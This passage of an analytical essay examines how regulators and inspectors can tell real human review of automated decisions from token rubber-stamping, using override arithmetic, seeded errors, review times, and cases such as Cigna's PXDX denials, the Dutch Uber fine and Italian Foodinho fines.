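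Suppose the bank's system makes 400 recommendations a day for 25 working days, and 400 of the 10,000 are wrong. Each decision is a yes or a no, so rejecting a wrong recommendation corrects it and rejecting a right one creates an error. A careful reviewer rejects 200 of the wrong recommendations and 96 of the 9,600 right ones. A careless reviewer rejects 3% at random without opening the files, so she rejects 12 wrong recommendations and 288 right ones.

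| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected, of 400 | 200 | 12 | 0 |
| Right recommendations rejected, of 9,600 | 96 | 288 | 0 |
| Override rate | 2.96% | 3% | 0% |
| Errors remaining | 296 | 676 | 400 |

The two reviewers have almost identical override rates, but the careful one reduces errors by about a quarter, while the careless one increases them by more than two-thirds. Comparing the override rates with the system's 4% error rate doesn't help, because the careless reviewer's rate is slightly closer to it.

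A reviewer who approves everything does less damage than a careless one who rejects files at random. If a regulator treated a low override rate as a breach, random rejection would be the first reviewer's easiest way to comply. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* slightly overstates the case against operators who never override. An officer might read every file and never find enough evidence to reject a recommendation. That would be very suspicious over 10,000 files, but it would mean little over 50 files with only two errors to find.

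The example leads to a general condition. Let E be the number of errors the system makes, R the number of overrides, and p the share of overrides that are right. Every right override removes an error and every wrong one adds an error, so the number remaining is

E − pR + (1 − p)R = E + R(1 − 2p).

This is smaller than E only if p is greater than one half, so in a yes-or-no decision, overriding reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. The careful reviewer is right in 200 of 296 overrides, or 68%, compared with 4% for the careless reviewer. The careless reviewer's share is so low because a person who rejects at random is right only as often as the system is wrong.

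The condition treats all errors as equally bad. If the bank thinks refusing a good applicant is three times as harmful as lending to someone who won't repay, overriding refusals is worthwhile once more than a quarter of those overrides are right. The condition also assumes only two possible answers. A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one, which leaves the number of errors unchanged. The test in her case is whether she corrects more wrong diagnoses than she makes right ones wrong.

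Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates two things that the override rate mixes up. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer tells wrong recommendations from right ones, and her criterion is how much evidence she wants before rejecting one. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, fail to reveal whether the design of a system has shifted people's criterion. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the standard formula for sensitivity to checking AI's work:

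d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA)

H is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects, FA is the share of right ones that she rejects, and Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. The careful reviewer rejects 50% of wrong recommendations and 1% of right ones, which gives her a d′ of about 2.3. The careless reviewer rejects 3% of each, so her d′ is zero, meaning that she can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

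The same paper gives a formula for the best criterion. If all errors are equally serious, the criterion equals the number of right recommendations for each wrong one, which is 24 here. The officer should then reject a recommendation only on evidence at least 24 times as likely to turn up when the system is wrong as when it is right. An employment record that contradicts the score could meet that standard, but a feeling that the applicant is reliable probably wouldn't.

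A reviewer needs stronger evidence to override the system as it improves. If only 100 of the 10,000 recommendations were wrong, the careful reviewer, with the same habits, would correct 50 errors and create 99. An inspector therefore can't judge her overrides without an estimate of how often the system is wrong.

### Planting errors

Seeded errors solve much of this problem because the inspector knows which recommendations are wrong. If the bank plants four a day for 25 days, the careful reviewer should catch about 50 of the 100 and the careless one about three. Even 20 seeded errors would be enough to tell them apart, since a pass mark of four catches would misjudge each of them fewer than three times in a thousand.

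But a reviewer who rejected half of all recommendations at random would also catch about 50 seeded errors, while rejecting 4,800 right answers. The inspector could identify her by her 50% override rate, so he needs to know both how many seeded errors a reviewer catches and how often she overrides. He can also use the two figures to estimate how many right answers she rejects. If the careful reviewer catches half of the seeded errors, she has presumably caught about 200 of the 400 real ones. The other 96 of her 296 overrides would then be mistakes.

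That inference works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. A bank that plants its own errors could cheat by making them absurd, like a surgeon with an income of zero, or by telling staff which week the test will run. An inspector could avoid this by choosing the files herself and basing the planted errors on mistakes the system has made, such as counting parental leave as unemployment. She would need access to the bank's live system and a reliable way to stop fictional cases from affecting real people.

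The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls this method "mystery shopping". The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, also recommends regularly planting anomalies and measuring how accurately and quickly staff respond, but only in tests that do not harm individuals or the operators' performance.

### What 1.2 seconds can prove

The best-known evidence about review times comes from Cigna, an American health insurer. Two news organisations, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, obtained internal records on PXDX, a system that compares the diagnosis on a medical bill with a list of diagnoses that justify the test or treatment. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used it to refuse more than 300,000 payment requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000. A former Cigna doctor said that clicking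 to submit 50 cases took ten seconds.

At an average of 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours in total. Some of these claims may have received real attention, but if opening a patient's file and considering it takes five minutes, the doctors could have done this for at most 1,200 claims, or 0.4%, even if they had spent no time on the rest.

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them, but declined to elaborate. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) said that PXDX is simple code-matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", which covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and applies only after the patient has received treatment. On a page responding to the reporting, Cigna added that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PXDX and that its medical directors review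 those where the codes don't match. *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, published by Becker's, reports that, according to the company, a physician reviews these claims individually and receives no more than 50 at a time.

A doctor can approve any computer's output without reading it, so it doesn't matter here whether the software counts as AI. The percentages measure how many patients a careless refusal might affect, but not how carefully the doctors reviewed the refusals. Cigna's best point is that matching codes is so simple that a doctor may have little to consider. A second may be enough to confirm that a code is missing from a list.

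An inspector needs to know more than whether a patient needed a test. Cigna refused to pay $350 for Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test, saying it was not "medically necessary". An outside doctor who read his records concluded that it was, and the test had confirmed a deficiency. In 2025 a federal judge let part of a proposed class action over PXDX proceed, and Courthouse News reports that he relied on Cigna's requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care.

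Very short review times strongly suggest that an officer did not review the case, but longer times are only weak evidence that they did. If the bank's software blocks the "approve" button for a minute, an officer can leave the file open and wait. A single minimum time would also not suit every kind of case, so an inspector would do better to measure how long competent reviewers take over similar cases and compare that with the log. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests that organisations estimate this by running through the process several times with their reviewers, using artificial data if necessary.

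Outsiders may never see the log. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that some insurers deny that an algorithm handled the plaintiffs' claims, which can be hard to disprove. In the Cigna lawsuit, the company had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, and the two sides were still arranging to question witnesses, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). An inspector with the legal power to demand the timing records could have checked them in an afternoon.

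### Logs, reasons and decisions without the machine

Logs of what a reviewer opened have the same weakness as logs of time. If the loan officer never opened the employment record, she didn't check it, but opening it doesn't prove she read it. The EDPS recommends auditing a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%, and including different outcomes. The ICO found that recruitment managers who examined high-scoring candidates often neglected low-scoring ones, which an audit of only successful applications would have missed.

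Logging overrides can also discourage reviewers from making them. In Poland's employment offices, a handbook told advisers that the system recorded every change they made. One adviser recalled a trainer warning them not to correct the profiles "because the Ministry will check it", according to research that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites. Advisers rarely went against the algorithm. An inspector should therefore examine acceptances at least as closely as overrides.

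Written reasons are most convincing when they contain something the system did not supply. "Applicant confirmed by phone that she was on parental leave" is good evidence of review, but "I have considered all the circumstances" is not, because staff can paste it into every file. Even detailed reasons prove little if a language model drafted them. An inspector could also give an officer some of her recent files and ask what would have changed her decision in each. She may well have forgotten the applicants, but if she has been reviewing properly, she should still be able to discuss the evidence.

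An inspector can also check how reviewers decide without the machine. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests regularly giving them a case to decide by themselves. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes recording their judgement before they see the recommendation, then tracking how often the two differ. If an officer judges half of a set of applicants creditworthy by herself but refuses nearly all of them once she sees low scores, the scores are determining her decisions.

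That isn't necessarily bad. In the knee study, the AI corrected the clinicians far more often than it misled them, so they were usually right to change their minds. This comparison measures the machine's influence, but an inspector still needs some idea of who was right to decide whether that influence is excessive. Officers can also game the comparison. An officer who knows she is taking a test will try harder, and one who has to enter a first opinion on every file may enter "approve" each time. An inspector could easily spot the repeated approvals, because they would not vary with the files.

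### What appeals leave out

Reversals on appeal are attractive as evidence because an appeal gives a decision a second look. In 2023 the chair of a congressional committee wrote to Cigna about its plans under Medicare Advantage, a privately run version of the public insurance for older Americans. ProPublica reported that patients appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded.

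The figures imply that Cigna or an outside reviewer reversed about 16% of all the refusals. If those reversals were correct, at least 16% of refusals were wrong, and the true share could be much higher because nobody re-examined the four-fifths that patients did not appeal. The 80% reversal rate on appeal can't be applied to all refusals, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. These refusals came from a different process from PXDX. An internal document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX refusal, so 95% of those refusals would stand even if every appeal succeeded.

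An organisation can therefore improve its figures by making appeals harder. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* warns that people may fail to object because they don't know the procedure or fear the consequences. It suggests also checking how accessible the process is, how long it takes, how often objections succeed and whether the same errors recur. The outcome can also depend on who hears the appeal. Another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal to pay for van Terheyden's test, and the outside reviewer reversed that decision seven months after the test.

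Appeals also miss errors in people's favour, because nobody contests a loan that the bank should not have granted. An inspector could avoid both gaps by drawing a random sample of all decisions, contested or not, and giving it to independent reviewers who can't see the score or the original result. This costs far more than counting appeals, but the bank can't influence which cases the reviewers examine.

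### When nobody knows the right answer

Seeded errors and the override condition require someone who can tell which recommendations are wrong. A surgeon can eventually see whether a ligament is torn, but a bank can't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans. Hiring is harder still, because an employer never sees how rejected candidates would have performed, and good managers can disagree about what good performance is.

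An inspector can still test whether reviewers catch errors of fact. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a hiring system in which one component transcribes what applicants say and another evaluates them. The main risk it identifies is that the transcription makes more errors for certain applicants, which undermines their evaluation. Reviewers who notice this should ignore the AI's evaluation and assess the applicant independently. They can recognise a garbled transcript without defining the ideal employee, so an inspector could plant a few garbled transcripts, or a CV attached to the wrong name, and count how many reviewers object.

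She could also vary only the score. Suppose she gives the same 50 applications to two groups of managers, showing one group high scores and the other low scores. If almost everyone with a high score gets an interview and almost everyone with a low score doesn't, the managers are following the score, regardless of who the best candidates are. Some difference would be reasonable, because a score can be informative, but a complete reversal would be hard to reconcile with a claim that the managers make the decision.

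These tests would not detect a manager who reads everything attentively but has poor judgement. In hiring, an inspector can show that someone examined the evidence and was willing to depart from the score, but often can't show that the review improved the decision. Counting overrides is especially dangerous here because, without correct answers to check decisions against, no one would notice if an employer met a 3% override target by rejecting the software's advice at random.

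### Process standards and outcome standards

A process standard requires an organisation to take certain steps, such as training its reviewers, limiting their caseload and keeping logs, while an outcome standard requires a result, such as catching at least 40% of seeded errors or making fewer mistakes with review than without it. Process standards are easier to check, and the bank can know in advance whether it complies. But the bank could satisfy them all while its officers approved each recommendation in four seconds.

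Outcome standards are harder to fake and, unlike training records, can show that review does harm. But they require enough cases with known answers, and an employer that makes 20 hires a year can't test its only manager on 100 seeded errors. A fixed pass mark could also be unfair to reviewers whose system makes only subtle mistakes, and it would encourage organisations to lobby for easy test files.

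Existing guidance mostly describes processes but has begun to include outcomes. The EDPS checklist includes questions about job descriptions, workload quotas and training, and also about error detection rates. It sets no target for those rates, and the EDPS states that it did not design the checklist as a formal compliance test. An inspector therefore has good questions to ask, but the checklist doesn't define which answers would count as failing.

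Bauer proposes that a provider guarantee the outcome of human oversight by promising to pay its client if the oversight fails. Only a provider confident in its reviewers could afford to promise a large sum. The payment has to exceed the loss because clients can't prove every failure. If they can prove one in four, full compensation requires paying four times the loss for each proven failure. But courts may refuse to enforce such a multiple, and Bauer knows of no court that has recognised maintaining human skill as an interest that could justify it. The scheme also depends on proving failures, which is the original problem, and it would compensate the client bank rather than the applicant.

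Bauer's claim that a provider can certify oversight only through such a promise is too strong, because a seeded test measures much of the same ability directly. At a bank with thousands of files, an inspector could use process records to find the worst cases quickly, as the Cigna times make possible, and then test the reviewers whose records look acceptable with seeded errors. A small employer would probably have to rely on process records and a careful reading of individual cases.

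### Claims without evidence

Organisations have little reason to run these tests if they can just announce that a human is in the loop. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", after greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates its environmental record. They also object to the loop metaphor. A remotely controlled robot has a real loop, because its sensors send information to a person who sends instructions back. A loan decision has no such return path, and the phrase doesn't specify what the person sees, when they can intervene or whether intervening changes anything.

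They suggest asking what effect the human is supposed to have and whether any research demonstrates it. They consider a claim of human oversight likely to be humanwashing if the person has no evident effect on decisions. It is fair to ask this of anyone who advertises human oversight, but an effect can also go unseen because nobody has looked for it. For example, a small clinic may have excellent reviewers but no study showing their effect.

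Governments make the same kind of unsupported claim. Crick cites a 2022 review of 41 policies on human oversight by Ben Green, who found that the policies often relied on people to do things that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably. The ICO cites two surveys, but neither tested whether anyone's checking caught an error. In the British government's survey of AI adopters, 67% reported "significant" checking. In a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals, by a company that sells background checks, 37% reported automating rejections entirely. These results don't contradict each other, because the surveys covered different groups.

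Cigna's published replies include several percentages, such as the share of claims it pays automatically and the share it refuses. They leave out how often a doctor looked at a claim the software had flagged and decided to pay it, which is the figure that would best support Cigna's account of individual review.

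## What has been punished, and who pays when review fails?

An inspector can show that there was no reviewer much more easily than that a reviewer isn't reviewing, which requires timing records or planted errors. On 21 August 2026 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically, without a human reviewer, between 2018 and 2022. This is the largest fine so far for automated decisions under the GDPR.

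### The Uber fine

The case began in France, where 171 drivers took their complaints to a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The organisation complained to CNIL, France's data protection regulator, in 2020, according to CNIL's notice on the case, *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

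Uber's software monitored how drivers behaved and how customers rated them, and suspended the accounts of drivers it flagged for suspected fraud. Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives the examples of taking unnecessary detours to inflate a fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Low customer ratings also led to suspension and, if they persisted, to permanent deactivation, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Either way, the driver immediately stopped earning through Uber.

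The Dutch authority found that Uber had made solely automated decisions with serious consequences, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts, and had not told drivers enough about them. For the first finding, it relied on "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process", according to the CNIL. The authority hasn't published how much of the fine relates to each breach.

Because of that finding, the authority avoided most of the difficulties an inspector at the bank would face. It did not need to establish how long anyone had looked at a driver's record or whether they would have noticed a mistake. If an account closes as soon as a rating falls below a threshold, the system's design is enough to prove the breach.

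*Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) puts Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025 at about €44.5 billion. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, or about €1.78 billion for Uber. The €825 million fine was about 1.85% of turnover and 46% of the maximum. The EU AI Act's ceiling for large companies that breach its oversight duties is 3% of turnover. The Dutch authority based the fine on turnover in 2025, although the conduct had ended in 2022. Uber grew a great deal in those years, so the delay raised the maximum.

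Uber calls the fine disproportionate and says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That count covers a single year, leaves out drivers suspended temporarily or on suspicion of fraud, and is smaller than the number of French complainants. The fine would sound excessive if it related only to those 126 drivers, at about €6.5 million each, but the authority has not published its own count, so outsiders can't tell how many drivers the fine relates to.

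Uber also told the Associated Press that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). The authority agrees that the violations have stopped. Uber may therefore need less deterring today, but that doesn't excuse what happened before 2022, and other companies may still need deterring.

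The two sides also disagree about the facts. The authority found that software sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings, while Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports a slightly different position, that Uber *no longer* permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone. This would imply that it once did, though the wording may only be a loose paraphrase.

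Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final decision. Even if it wins on permanent deactivations, it will still have to defend the temporary ones. The company says these were usually brief and that a person reviewed suspected fraud before any deactivation became permanent. But a review after the suspension can't restore the income a driver has lost. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that a human being should have looked at these decisions first. Uber's better argument may be that a very short suspension doesn't affect a driver significantly enough for Article 22 to apply.

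IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) predicts that the appeal will help define the boundary between a system that flags a case for someone to decide and one whose recommendation people merely rubber-stamp. It might, but if the court agrees that no person took part, it could decide the appeal without saying how carefully a person would have had to review each case. And as Sterling notes, companies often get large European fines reduced or overturned after years of appeals.

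### When there was a reviewer on paper

Uber had already defended its human reviewers in a different case, which four drivers brought in Amsterdam after Uber deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. According to the law firm De Clercq, Uber told the district court that its software only detected possible fraud, and that a specialised team then investigated and two of its employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. The court accepted this explanation and found meaningful human intervention. In a statement to Vice welcoming the ruling, Uber mentioned "manual reviews by our specialist team".

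The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding in April 2023. Uber said its risk team in Krakow had investigated every case manually, but the court did not think Uber had shown that the review was much more than symbolic. WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, notes that the court had no examples of, or figures on, drivers the team had contacted after a first warning and temporary block but before deciding whether to deactivate them permanently. Nobody had spoken to the four drivers or heard their side.

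Uber's own documents also counted against it. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) explains that the court considered a privacy statement in which Uber told users it made an "automated decision" when deactivating people it had identified as fraudsters. The court also noted that the messages to the drivers were very general.

The district court treated a rule that two employees must agree, a version of the "four-eyes" principle, as good evidence of review. The appeal court asked what the employees had actually done. This is a promising way to enforce the duty, because the drivers did not have to prove that anyone in Krakow had been careless. Uber had to show that the review was real, and it could not. The GDPR supports this approach by requiring organisations to show that they comply. A bank in the same position would need more than a policy requiring a loan officer's approval. It might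 produce notes of phone calls to applicants, or figures showing how often officers granted loans that the system had recommended refusing.

The court ordered Uber to give the drivers the personal data behind its decisions, but did not fine the company. It rejected the argument that details of how the platforms detected fraud were trade secrets. According to Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose barrister Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer, the court considered such secrecy disproportionate to the harm that unexplained dismissals did to workers.

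The drivers' union ADCU reports that the district court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in October 2023 because the company had still not given two of the drivers the information about its reasons that the appeal court had told it to disclose. The court imposed no separate penalty for the symbolic review.

The appeal court ruled the same day on two requests for data, one by six Uber drivers and one by three drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company. It held that several other processes were automated decisions too, including assigning rides, calculating prices and scoring drivers for the probability of fraud. Metikoš (2023), a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, notes that academics have debated whether the right to useful information covers every automated decision or only those that Article 22 restricts.

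### Food delivery and credit cards

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has twice fined Foodinho, which runs Glovo's delivery business in Italy. Foodinho gave its roughly 19,000 riders an "excellence" score that affected which shifts they could book. In 2021 the Garante fined it €2.6 million, partly because riders had no procedures for getting a person to intervene or for contesting the algorithm's decisions. Foodinho had also not explained the system properly or made sure that the scores were accurate and fair.

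In October 2022 a 26-year-old Glovo rider, Sebastian Galassi, died in a road accident in Florence while making a delivery. The platform then sent him an automated message saying it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms. The Garante opened a new investigation and fined Foodinho €5 million in November 2024. It again found that the company had used automated systems to rate riders and assign orders without guaranteeing human intervention or a way to contest the results. The fine also covered other breaches, such as misuse of riders' location data and facial recognition.

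The second case suggests that the first fine did not solve the problem. It also shows how a reviewer can help, since anyone who had checked why Galassi had stopped delivering would have found out that he was dead, and the message would probably never have gone out.

A German case comes closest to the bank in the running example. In September 2025 Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 for refusing credit card applications automatically. Several of the customers had good credit ratings, and when they asked why the company had refused them, it did not explain adequately. The commissioner reduced the fine because the company had cooperated and improved its procedures, and did not name the company.

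The outcomes differ mainly according to whether anyone claimed to have reviewed the decision:

| Case | Human involvement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Dutch authority, 2026 | None, according to the authority | €824,990,000 fine, under appeal |
| Uber, Amsterdam appeal, 2023 | A risk team whose review Uber could not prove | Order to disclose data, then €584,000 for not fully complying |
| Foodinho, 2021 | No procedure for riders to obtain it | €2.6 million fine, with other breaches |
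| Foodinho, 2024 | Again not guaranteed | €5 million fine, with other breaches |
| Hamburg financial company, 2025 | None | €492,000 fine, with failure to explain |

None of these companies received a fine for token review alone, and no regulator or court elsewhere appears to have imposed one. The Amsterdam appeal ruling comes closest, but it only helped four drivers find out why they had lost their accounts. In every case that ended in a fine, the company had also broken a duty to inform or explain. A regulator can usually check whether a company met that duty by reading what it sent to people.

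This pattern gives a bank that refuses loans automatically another reason to add a token reviewer. Having her click to confirm each refusal wouldn't satisfy the law, but an authority would have to investigate to establish a breach that would otherwise be obvious, and the bank might consider that worth her salary.

Enforcement is also slow. The French drivers complained in 2020, and the Dutch authority fined Uber six years later, about four years after the conduct had ended. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in 2024, for sending their data to the United States. In the Hamburg case, a smaller authority also acted on refused credit applications, but its fine of €492,000 would be small for a large bank.

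### The person who takes the blame

Companies paid in all these cases, and nobody penalised the employees in Krakow. But individual reviewers are sometimes held responsible. Courts have sanctioned lawyers personally for citing fake cases generated by AI, and Italy's Law 132 makes officials solely responsible for decisions in which their administration used AI.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how people may wrongly assign responsibility for an accident to a human operator who had little control over an automated system. Elish coined the term by analogy with a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

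One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, with unreliable readings and little practice in that situation, and they stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that calling the crash human error hides how automation had shaped what they knew and could do, much as Bainbridge had warned in 1983.

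In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the system failed, but she had been looking at her phone. America's National Transportation Safety Board named her inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately and for doing too little to supervise its operators or keep them from becoming complacent. Uber had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

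Prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Her share of the blame was real, so the case only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. But Uber had assigned one person to spend hours at a time watching a system that rarely required intervention, and she was the only one a criminal court punished.

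The loan officer could end up in a similar position. If the bank gives her 400 files a day and a regulator later discovers that she has been approving refusals without reading them, the bank could dismiss her and announce that it has dealt with the problem. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, the failure is largely the bank's if that caseload left her unable to find the errors. If she had the time, information and power to correct them but ignored the files, it is fair to hold her responsible as well.

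### Who compensates the person harmed?

Fines go to the state, so people whose accounts or applications a company wrongly rejected must claim compensation separately. The GDPR entitles people to compensation for financial or other harm caused by a breach of its rules, so a driver could claim for income lost through an unlawful suspension. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action against Uber, according to Sterling.

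Another foundation has already sued Uber in the Netherlands over how its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the claim, argues that no human takes a meaningful part in either decision. The foundation is claiming on behalf of drivers in seven countries who have worked through the app since December 2020. Oxera, an economic consultancy it hired, provisionally estimates that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset now earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In a British dataset, the share was 66.7% and the average loss £5,337. The court has not yet tested these estimates.

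A refused loan applicant would find it harder to calculate her loss. She might be able to show that she had to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, but she would also have to prove that the bank broke the law. If the loan officer read her file carefully and still made a mistake, Article 22 gives her no claim, because the decision was not solely automated.

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive (2022) was meant to make some legal claims involving AI easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer notes that no replacement is planned.

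The withdrawal had a limited effect on human review, because the preamble to the proposal excluded cases in which an AI system only gave information or advice and a person then made the decision. The Commission reasoned that the damage in such cases could be traced back to a human act, so proving the cause was no harder than usual. This exclusion would have applied to the bank's loan system and to most of the AI recommendations that anthropocentric principles are about.

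The Commission's reasoning works if the reviewer actually made the decision. If she approved the recommendation in four seconds, the damage can be traced to her click, but the click explains almost nothing about why the applicant was refused. In effect, the proposal would have treated a token reviewer as the cause of the harm, the mistake Elish warned about.

The EU did adopt a new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault, and it expressly covers software, including AI. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, for example where technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely.

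Suppose AI software wrongly marks a mammogram as normal, and a radiologist agrees after a glance. Under the directive, the manufacturer can't reduce its liability to the patient by arguing that the radiologist should have caught the error. It can still argue that the software wasn't defective, since nobody can expect it to find every tumour. The patient might reply that the manufacturer failed to build in the oversight measures the AI Act requires. A breach of mandatory safety rules can lead a court to presume a defect, so patients could enforce those design duties themselves through product liability claims. They can't make this argument yet, because the AI Act's rules for medical devices don't apply until August 2028.

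The directive does not help the loan applicant, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses or discrimination. It also applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A patient may soon be able to claim against the software's maker, but people wrongly refused a loan or a job must rely on data protection, discrimination or contract law.

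### The nH Predict lawsuit

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, tests whether people can sue over a company's promise of a human decision. UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued the company in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that it relied on the tool to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary, and that it disciplined employees who departed from the predictions. UnitedHealth says the tool only helps to plan care and that its medical directors decide what to cover.

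The complaint puts nH Predict's error rate at 90%, because about nine in ten patients who appealed won. As with Cigna's appeals, that rate can't be applied to refusals that nobody contested. The families say only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so appeals would have overturned about one refusal in 550.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law takes precedence over them, but he let two go ahead, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had told patients in its policy documents that its clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. If software made them instead, the company may have broken its contract, and the court can consider that question without deciding whether each patient needed more care.

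The ruling did not establish that UnitedHealth had done anything wrong. To win, the families would have to show how its medical directors used the predictions, and that depends heavily on the company's internal records. The contract claim is one of the more promising routes to compensation because it treats an insurer's statement that physicians make the decisions as a promise. But an insurer could avoid such a claim by deleting that statement from its documents, and an applicant refused by a bank usually has no contract with the bank.

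Under Bauer's scheme, a provider would strengthen its promise of human oversight by agreeing to pay its client more than the actual loss if that oversight failed. The payment has to be larger still if the people or software checking the AI rely on the same underlying model, because they may share its mistakes and leave failures undetected. Bauer's mathematical model examines whether courts would enforce payments that large. In English law, for instance, a court may enforce a payment above the actual loss if it protects a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that preserving people's ability to take over from AI could count as such an interest, but only once clients are paying for it, and they won't pay until courts enforce the promises. The market can therefore get stuck with ordinary compensation, which is too low to distinguish good reviewers from token ones. If insurers stop covering AI failures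 for long enough, even a working market could collapse and not recover when cover returns. A computer has checked the core of the proof, but this doesn't validate the assumptions about courts or the numbers, which Bauer calibrated from legal sources and earlier work rather than estimating them from contracts or rulings. Bauer runs a compliance firm and has published a book for practitioners that draws on this research, and the paper discloses both interests. The model helps explain why a market for guaranteed oversight might fail to develop, but it isn't evidence that such a market would work.

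## Should the duty of human review be kept, changed or dropped?

Reviewers often miss an AI system's errors. Regulators have fined companies for having no reviewer, but never only because the review was a token one. Lawmakers could strengthen the duty of review, move it to someone else or abolish it. The right choice depends on what they want a reviewer to achieve.

### What is a reviewer for?

As Crick explains, the American legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price found in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that organisations put people into automated systems for different reasons, such as to correct the system, justify its decisions, take responsibility for them or slow the system down. They also describe a dignitary role, in which a person takes part out of respect for whoever the decision affects, and a "warm body" role, which exists only to preserve somebody's job.

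Five of these purposes matter for the loan officer:

| Purpose | What it takes at the bank | Would a near-perfect system make it unnecessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | She removes more mistakes than she adds | Yes, unless she knows things the system doesn't |
| Respecting the applicant | Somebody considers the applicant's circumstances | No |
| Giving reasons | Somebody can explain and defend the refusal | No, though software can help |
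| Fixing responsibility | An identifiable person or body answers for the refusal | No, but the bank itself could answer |
| Slowing the process | Refusals don't take effect at once | Mostly, and a timer could do it anyway |

These purposes can conflict. If the officer spends 20 minutes on the phone with an applicant, she shows him respect, but she may also be charmed into lending him money he can't repay. A bank concerned only with errors might therefore forbid the call.

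Of the purposes of human review, token review serves responsibility worst, although the click does record who approved the decision. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued in 2018 that meaningful human control has two conditions (summarised by Crick). The system must respond to relevant human reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to people who understand their role and can bear responsibility for the consequences. Review by an officer who approves a refusal in four seconds meets neither condition. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that American policymakers are nevertheless making human review their default safeguard for AI in government, on the assumption that accountability survives as long as a person looks at the output.

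### Keep the duty and strengthen it

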